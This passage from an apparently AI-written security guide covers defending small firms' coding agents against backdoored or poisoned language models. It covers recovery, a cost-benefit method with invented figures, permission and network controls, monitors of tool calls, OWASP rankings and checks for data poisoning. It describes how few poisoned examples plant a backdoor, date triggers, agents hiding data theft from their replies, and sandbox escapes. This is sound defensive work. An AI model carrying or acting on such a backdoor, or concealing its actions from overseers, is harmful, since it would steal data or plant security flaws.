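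With a backdoored model the company has to do all of this and then find another model. It can't delete the bad part, because the backdoor lies among the same numbers that let the agent fix bugs, and methods for removing it are unreliable. How far back the company must go depends on where the attacker interfered:

- If someone altered the finished file, the company can download the original again, which is about as easy as replacing a package.
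- If the fine-tuning data was poisoned, somebody has to find the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model.
- If the poison was in the pretraining data, only the laboratory can correct it, and that may mean repeating the most expensive stage of training.

People fine-tune and compress popular models and merge them with others to make new ones. Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors in a base model survived clean fine-tuning, so every model derived from a backdoored one is suspect until someone shows otherwise. A package registry can usually list the packages that depend on a bad one, because they have to declare that dependency to work. A fine-tuned model, however, runs without a record of its parent. If its publisher left the parent out or listed the wrong one, a warning about the parent won't reach the people who use the fine-tuned model.

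Models trained on a backdoored model's answers are a less certain case. If the trigger never appeared in the questions, the answers would look normal and the new model would have had little chance to learn the planted response, so discarding every such model would be excessive. However, the answers of DeepSeek-R1 seem to have passed on a bias to a smaller model, so it would be rash to assume that nothing had carried over.

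The repair agent has also been changing code. Suppose it made 30 accepted repairs a month and the company discovered the backdoor after six months. An engineer would have to review 180 repairs, any of which could contain a subtle security flaw, and any later code that copied from them. Reviewing the repairs alone, at an hour each, would take more than a month of full-time work. If the engineer found nothing wrong, the trigger might never have appeared, or the flaws might be too well hidden to find.

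This estimate, like the general claim that models are harder to recover from, is an inference from how people reuse models and from experiments in which backdoors survived attempts to remove them, because no company has yet had to recover from a confirmed attack of this kind. Package attacks have happened often enough for companies to rehearse their response, but the first company to discover a backdoored model would have to work out a procedure during the incident.

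## What a security team with limited resources should do first

The firm with the repair agent has only one engineer with a few weeks to spare, so preparing for a backdoored model leaves less time to defend against stolen credentials and hostile bug reports. The engineer can compare tasks by the expected loss each one avoids per hour of work. Expected loss is the chance of an attack in a year multiplied by the damage it would do. The agent's permissions limit that damage. For example, the agent can't delete a database it has no access to.

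Suppose threat i has a yearly chance pᵢ and would cost Dᵢ. A control that takes h hours and removes a share eᵢ of the expected loss from each threat saves

(e₁p₁D₁ + e₂p₂D₂ + …) / h

per hour. The control gets the same credit for making an attack half as likely as for making it half as costly. It also gets credit for every threat it affects, so one that helps a little against several threats can beat one that helps a lot against a single threat.

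### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Package compromise and prompt injection each have a 10% chance of happening in a year, a backdoored model has a 0.5% chance, and each would cost $1 million. The engineer can either set up outbound network control, which halves the expected loss from all three, or audit the model, which cuts the expected loss from backdoors by 80% but doesn't reduce the other two.

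| Threat | Expected yearly loss | Saved by network control | Saved by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package compromise | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Prompt injection | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Backdoored model | $5,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| Total | $205,000 | $102,500 | $4,000 |

The audit is the better defence against backdoors, but the network control saves about 26 times as much overall. If each took 40 hours, the network control would save about $2,560 per hour of work and the audit about $100.

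Nobody knows the true chance of a backdoored model, so it is more useful to ask how high that chance, b, would have to be for the audit to win. At equal cost the audit wins if

0.8b > 0.5(0.2 + b),

which means that b must exceed one third. If the audit costs a tenth as much, its saving per hour is ten times higher, and b only has to exceed about 1.3%. An engineer who can't say whether b is 0.1% or 1% can still be fairly confident that it is below one third. It is much harder to be confident that it is below 1.3% for a model from an unknown publisher, so the cost of the check matters a great deal.

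A quick enough check on the model should come before the network control, even if backdoored models are the smallest of the three threats. Suppose the engineer can compare the model file's fingerprint with the publisher's in 15 minutes, and this removes a fifth of the backdoor risk (again, invented figures). The check would save $1,000, or $4,000 per hour of work.

How much a control saves depends on which others are already in use. With the network control in place, the expected loss from backdoors is only $2,500, so an audit that removed 80% of it would save $2,000. The actual saving is probably lower, because both controls work best against simple uploads.

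### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that every attack would cost the same, but the case for the audit is stronger if a backdoor would do more damage than the other attacks. With b still at 0.5%, an audit that costs as much as the alternative is the better choice only if a backdoor would cost more than about $67 million. That threshold falls to about $2.7 million if the audit costs a tenth as much. A repair agent that wrote security flaws into a product with many customers could plausibly do that much damage.

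Averages also don't distinguish losses a firm can absorb from losses that would close it. A 0.5% chance of losing $20 million has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of losing $1 million. A small firm should worry more about the $20 million loss, for the same reason that people insure their houses even though the premiums exceed the average payout.

Sharing one model among many agents has a similar effect. If the firm runs 20 agents, the expected loss from every threat may grow twentyfold without changing their ranking. But if injections hit the agents independently, about two agents would be compromised in a typical year, whereas a backdoor with a date trigger could activate in all 20 on the same night.

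Sharing also reduces the audit time per agent, because one audit covers all 20. If the engineer had to write separate network rules for each agent, the audit would be the better choice once b exceeded about 0.65%, even if the audit took as long as writing the rules for one agent. If all the agents' traffic goes through a single proxy, the network control is shared too, and the threshold stays at one third.

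An engineer who is unsure of b can still do the calculation with an average, but the uncertainty can change what to do next. If the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that b is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%, the average is 0.59%, and about 85% of that comes from the pessimistic case. Finding out who fine-tuned the model, and whether anyone can vouch for them, might therefore be a better use of an hour than scanning, because the answer could rule out the pessimistic case or make it much more likely.

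### Controls that work against several threats

Wes suggests starting small, with one agent workflow that should work offline. The team would check which tools and network addresses the agent can actually use, remove its ability to upload anywhere, and confirm that the task still works. Many firms may not have done even this. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined two systems, and both let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and an outbound network connection. Two systems are a small sample, but these gaps would have helped an attacker whether the harmful command came from a package, an injection or a backdoor.

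**Least permission** means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The repair agent needs to read and change one repository, run the tests and propose a fix. It doesn't need to approve its own fix, publish packages or read the keys to the company's cloud account. Removing those permissions reduces the damage from all three threats, though the agent could still write a security flaw into the code.

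Permissions also tend to grow out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an imaginary purchasing agent whose owner reviews its broad access only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The penetration testers want a system to check each tool request in context instead of relying on fixed roles. That would be more precise, but a team with one engineer will get most of the early benefit from fixed limits.

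**Isolation** means running the agent in a workspace that contains nothing valuable and that the company destroys after each run. The Miasma malware that Kurmi described would have found little to steal there. Isolation does not protect the company from the code, which it deliberately takes out of the workspace. Agents also sometimes get out, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) refers to documented sandbox escapes during 2026.

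**Outbound network control** works best when it blocks every address except those on a short list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* overstates the protection when it says that such a list prevents data theft over the web even if an attacker has compromised the agent, because an approved address can also carry stolen data. The Shai-Hulud worm posted credentials in public repositories on GitHub, and a repair agent may well need to reach GitHub. A rule that allows the whole site would allow access to the attacker's repository as well as the company's. The company could keep its repository on an internal server or use a proxy that inspects each request, but both take more work. Outbound network control also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or writing bad code.

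Requests for **human approval** should be rare enough that people pay attention to them. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends approval for high-impact calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions. Almost every call the repair agent makes runs a command, so the engineer would get hundreds of requests a night and soon approve them as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's examples suit this agent better: system resets, outbound connections and the deletion of critical records. It also says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Even attentive reviewers will miss a harmful action that looks like ordinary work.

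**Short-lived credentials** expire when the job is complete. They are most useful against attackers who steal credentials and use them later. The Red Hat attackers used credentials that had leaked weeks earlier, which would have been useless if they had expired after an hour. Expiry doesn't help against a worm that uses a token within seconds, or against a backdoored agent that misuses its own valid credential during the run.

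**Logs** can make recovery much easier, though they don't prevent attacks. If the firm records which model version wrote each fix, it can find the suspect repairs after an incident without reviewing all of the agent's work. The log has to include tool calls, because Pallakonda and colleagues found that their agents' replies never mentioned the theft. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping agents in areas without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. It also warns that agent logs are often huge and repetitive, and that harmful actions taken under a trusted identity can look legitimate in them. A small team can't read all of this, so it would do better to set alerts for a few events, such as a blocked connection.

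The firm should also fix the exact version of every package and wait a week before accepting a new version. This would have avoided short-lived attacks such as the tampered Claude Code extension, but not a malicious package that went unnoticed for years. The wait also delays security updates, so the engineer needs a way to make exceptions. Tools that check for malicious installation scripts are a weaker substitute. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that Miasma's second wave ran its code from a different kind of installation file, which most such tools didn't inspect.

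### Controls for the model itself

Pinning the source takes the fewest resources of these measures. The engineer records who published the model, which version the agent uses and the file's fingerprint, and sets the harness to load only that file. Nobody can then replace the model without the change showing up. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's model, tools, prompt templates and safety services may come from different providers that update them independently, so if only the model is pinned, the other components can still change. Like a signature, pinning can't show that the model was safe to begin with.

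Comparing the model with its declared base takes more work, and the work recurs. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends making the comparison before deployment and after every update. In the worked example, a firm that updated its model every month and spent 40 hours on each audit would use 480 hours a year to save $4,000, or about $8 per hour of work. It would be better off updating twice a year or automating the comparison. The comparison also misses any backdoor already in the base model.

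A team that fine-tunes its own model can also vet the training data. Automatic guardrails did badly at this in tests by Boisvert and colleagues, so controlling where the examples come from is more promising than judging each one by its content. Attackers can still compromise a known source, as they did with Red Hat's publishing pipeline.

### What official guidance recommends

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the joint guidance on agents on 1 May with the American NSA, Britain's NCSC and the other agencies. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already ignore the limit on tasks. A repair agent that can change a commercial product's code is hard to call low-risk, even if an engineer reviews each fix.

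The guidance has little detail on backdoored models. It describes data poisoning as something that degrades or biases an agent's decisions, and it lists "model manipulation" among the ways an attacker might corrupt one agent in a group. It doesn't rank threats by likelihood or explain how to check a model's weights. It does recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. If extended to weights, this check would expose changes made after approval, but not a backdoor that was already there. The agencies also point readers to separate documents on training data and AI supply chains.

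The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. This approach mostly suits backdoored models, but existing frameworks assume that someone can inspect a suspicious component.

NIST's report on attacks against machine learning is mainly useful for sorting attacks into types. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, the report treats poisoning as a separate category from evasion attacks, which fool a finished model, and privacy attacks, which extract information from it. A team can use these categories to check that it hasn't forgotten a type of attack, but not to decide how to divide an engineer's time.

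The non-profit foundation OWASP publishes the closest thing to an official ranking of security risks for applications built on language models. It released the latest version in August (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the old and new position of each risk.

| Risk | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
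| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |

"Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. Its rise in the ranking supports the view that an agent's authority matters most, and Invicti reports that the agreement between practitioners' votes and recorded incidents was clearer for this change than for the others. A backdoored model could fall under either supply chain or poisoning, but both categories also cover many other problems, so their fourth and fifth places don't show where backdoors in weights would rank.

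The positions aren't estimates of likelihood either, because votes by practitioners count for three quarters of the result and incident data for one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

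That may be right, but the same kind of argument could be used to dismiss evidence against almost any high ranking. It also doesn't apply to backdoored models. Companies put a lot of work into blocking injections, but most have never checked a model's weights, so the shortage of confirmed backdoors isn't evidence of successful defence.

OWASP (2025) also has a separate list for agents, with hijacked goals first, misused tools second, abused identities and privileges third and supply-chain weaknesses fourth. Its example of a supply-chain weakness is an exploit involving a GitHub connector that agents use while running, rather than model weights.

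OWASP's general advice suits a small team better than its rankings do. OWASP advises developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools it. OWASP wrote this advice with prompt injection in mind, but it applies equally to a model that was backdoored from the start.

### Three teams with different problems

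The checks a team can run depend on how it gets its model. The table draws partly on Pallakonda and colleagues, who sorted their detection methods by what a defender needs to run them.

| Check | Hosted model | Downloaded weights | Fine-tuning on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing at high temperature | Only if the provider allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing with the base model | No | If the base model is public | Yes |
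| Training a clean counterpart | No | Rarely | Yes, with data it trusts |
| Reading the training examples | No | If the publisher releases them | Yes |

A team that rents a **hosted model** sends its requests to a provider and never sees the weights. It should spend almost all its time on the agent's surroundings. Network rules have to allow the provider's address, and the provider receives everything in the agent's context, so a hostile provider could read the company's code without a backdoor. The team's main decision about the model is whether to trust the provider, which it decides once. It should also ask for a fixed version, if the provider offers one, so that the model doesn't change without notice.

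The more pressing risk for this team may be the software between its agents and the provider. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Closing an exposed gateway and replacing its keys are ordinary security tasks that address a kind of attack already known to occur.

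This team can also check tool calls before they run. Checking 500 calls with the version of the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend would add about four minutes to a night's work. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano as the second model instead would cut false alarms from about nine a night to three or four, but the checks would take about 17 minutes and send parts of the agent's conversations to another company. The delay hardly matters for an agent that runs overnight, so the choice is mostly about privacy.

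The firm with the repair agent **runs downloaded weights**. After checking the file's fingerprint and limiting the agent's permissions, network access and credentials, its engineer should find out whether the firm needs the fine-tuned model. The engineer could spend a few hours running the laboratory's original model on 50 old bugs whose fixes are already known. If it repairs nearly as many as the fine-tuned model, the firm can use the original and doesn't have to trust whoever did the fine-tuning. This rules out a backdoor added during fine-tuning more reliably than any scan could.

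If the original model is much worse, the engineer can keep the fine-tuned one and run the high-temperature test on it. A few hundred ordinary requests take little compute, and an unexplained upload or download in any response would be a good reason to reject the model. A clean result should reassure the engineer only slightly, because the method has had little testing.

A team that is **fine-tuning on outside data** has more to do, since it can introduce a backdoor itself. A large clean dataset won't reliably dilute a few poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, while their share of the data had no consistent effect. Extra clean data may even help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, the backdoor activated on no more than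 2% of requests without the trigger in 31 of 36 backdoored models, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Because the number of poisoned examples matters, the team can limit how many examples it accepts from any one source. In the retail test by Boisvert and colleagues, the backdoor took hold at about 100 poisoned examples, so a limit of 40 per contributor would have forced an attacker to use at least three accounts. The right limit will differ between models and datasets. A limit is easy to apply but weak against anyone willing to open more accounts, so it works better if contributors have to prove who they are.

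Teams that make training data by recording a stronger agent at work can also apply the same kind of outbound list to that agent, so that it visits only websites they have chosen. This takes little effort and makes environment poisoning harder, although an attacker could still tamper with a site on the list.

This team is also best placed to train a clean version of the model for comparison, because it knows its own training recipe. It may not have data it can be sure is clean. Records that its own staff made and checked would be suitable, even if there are too few to train the final model, but nobody has tested how well the comparison works when the two datasets differ in size.

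The team should record the source of every fine-tuning example and keep the original model. If a contributor later turns out to be hostile, the team can repeat the fine-tuning without that contributor's examples instead of discarding the whole dataset.
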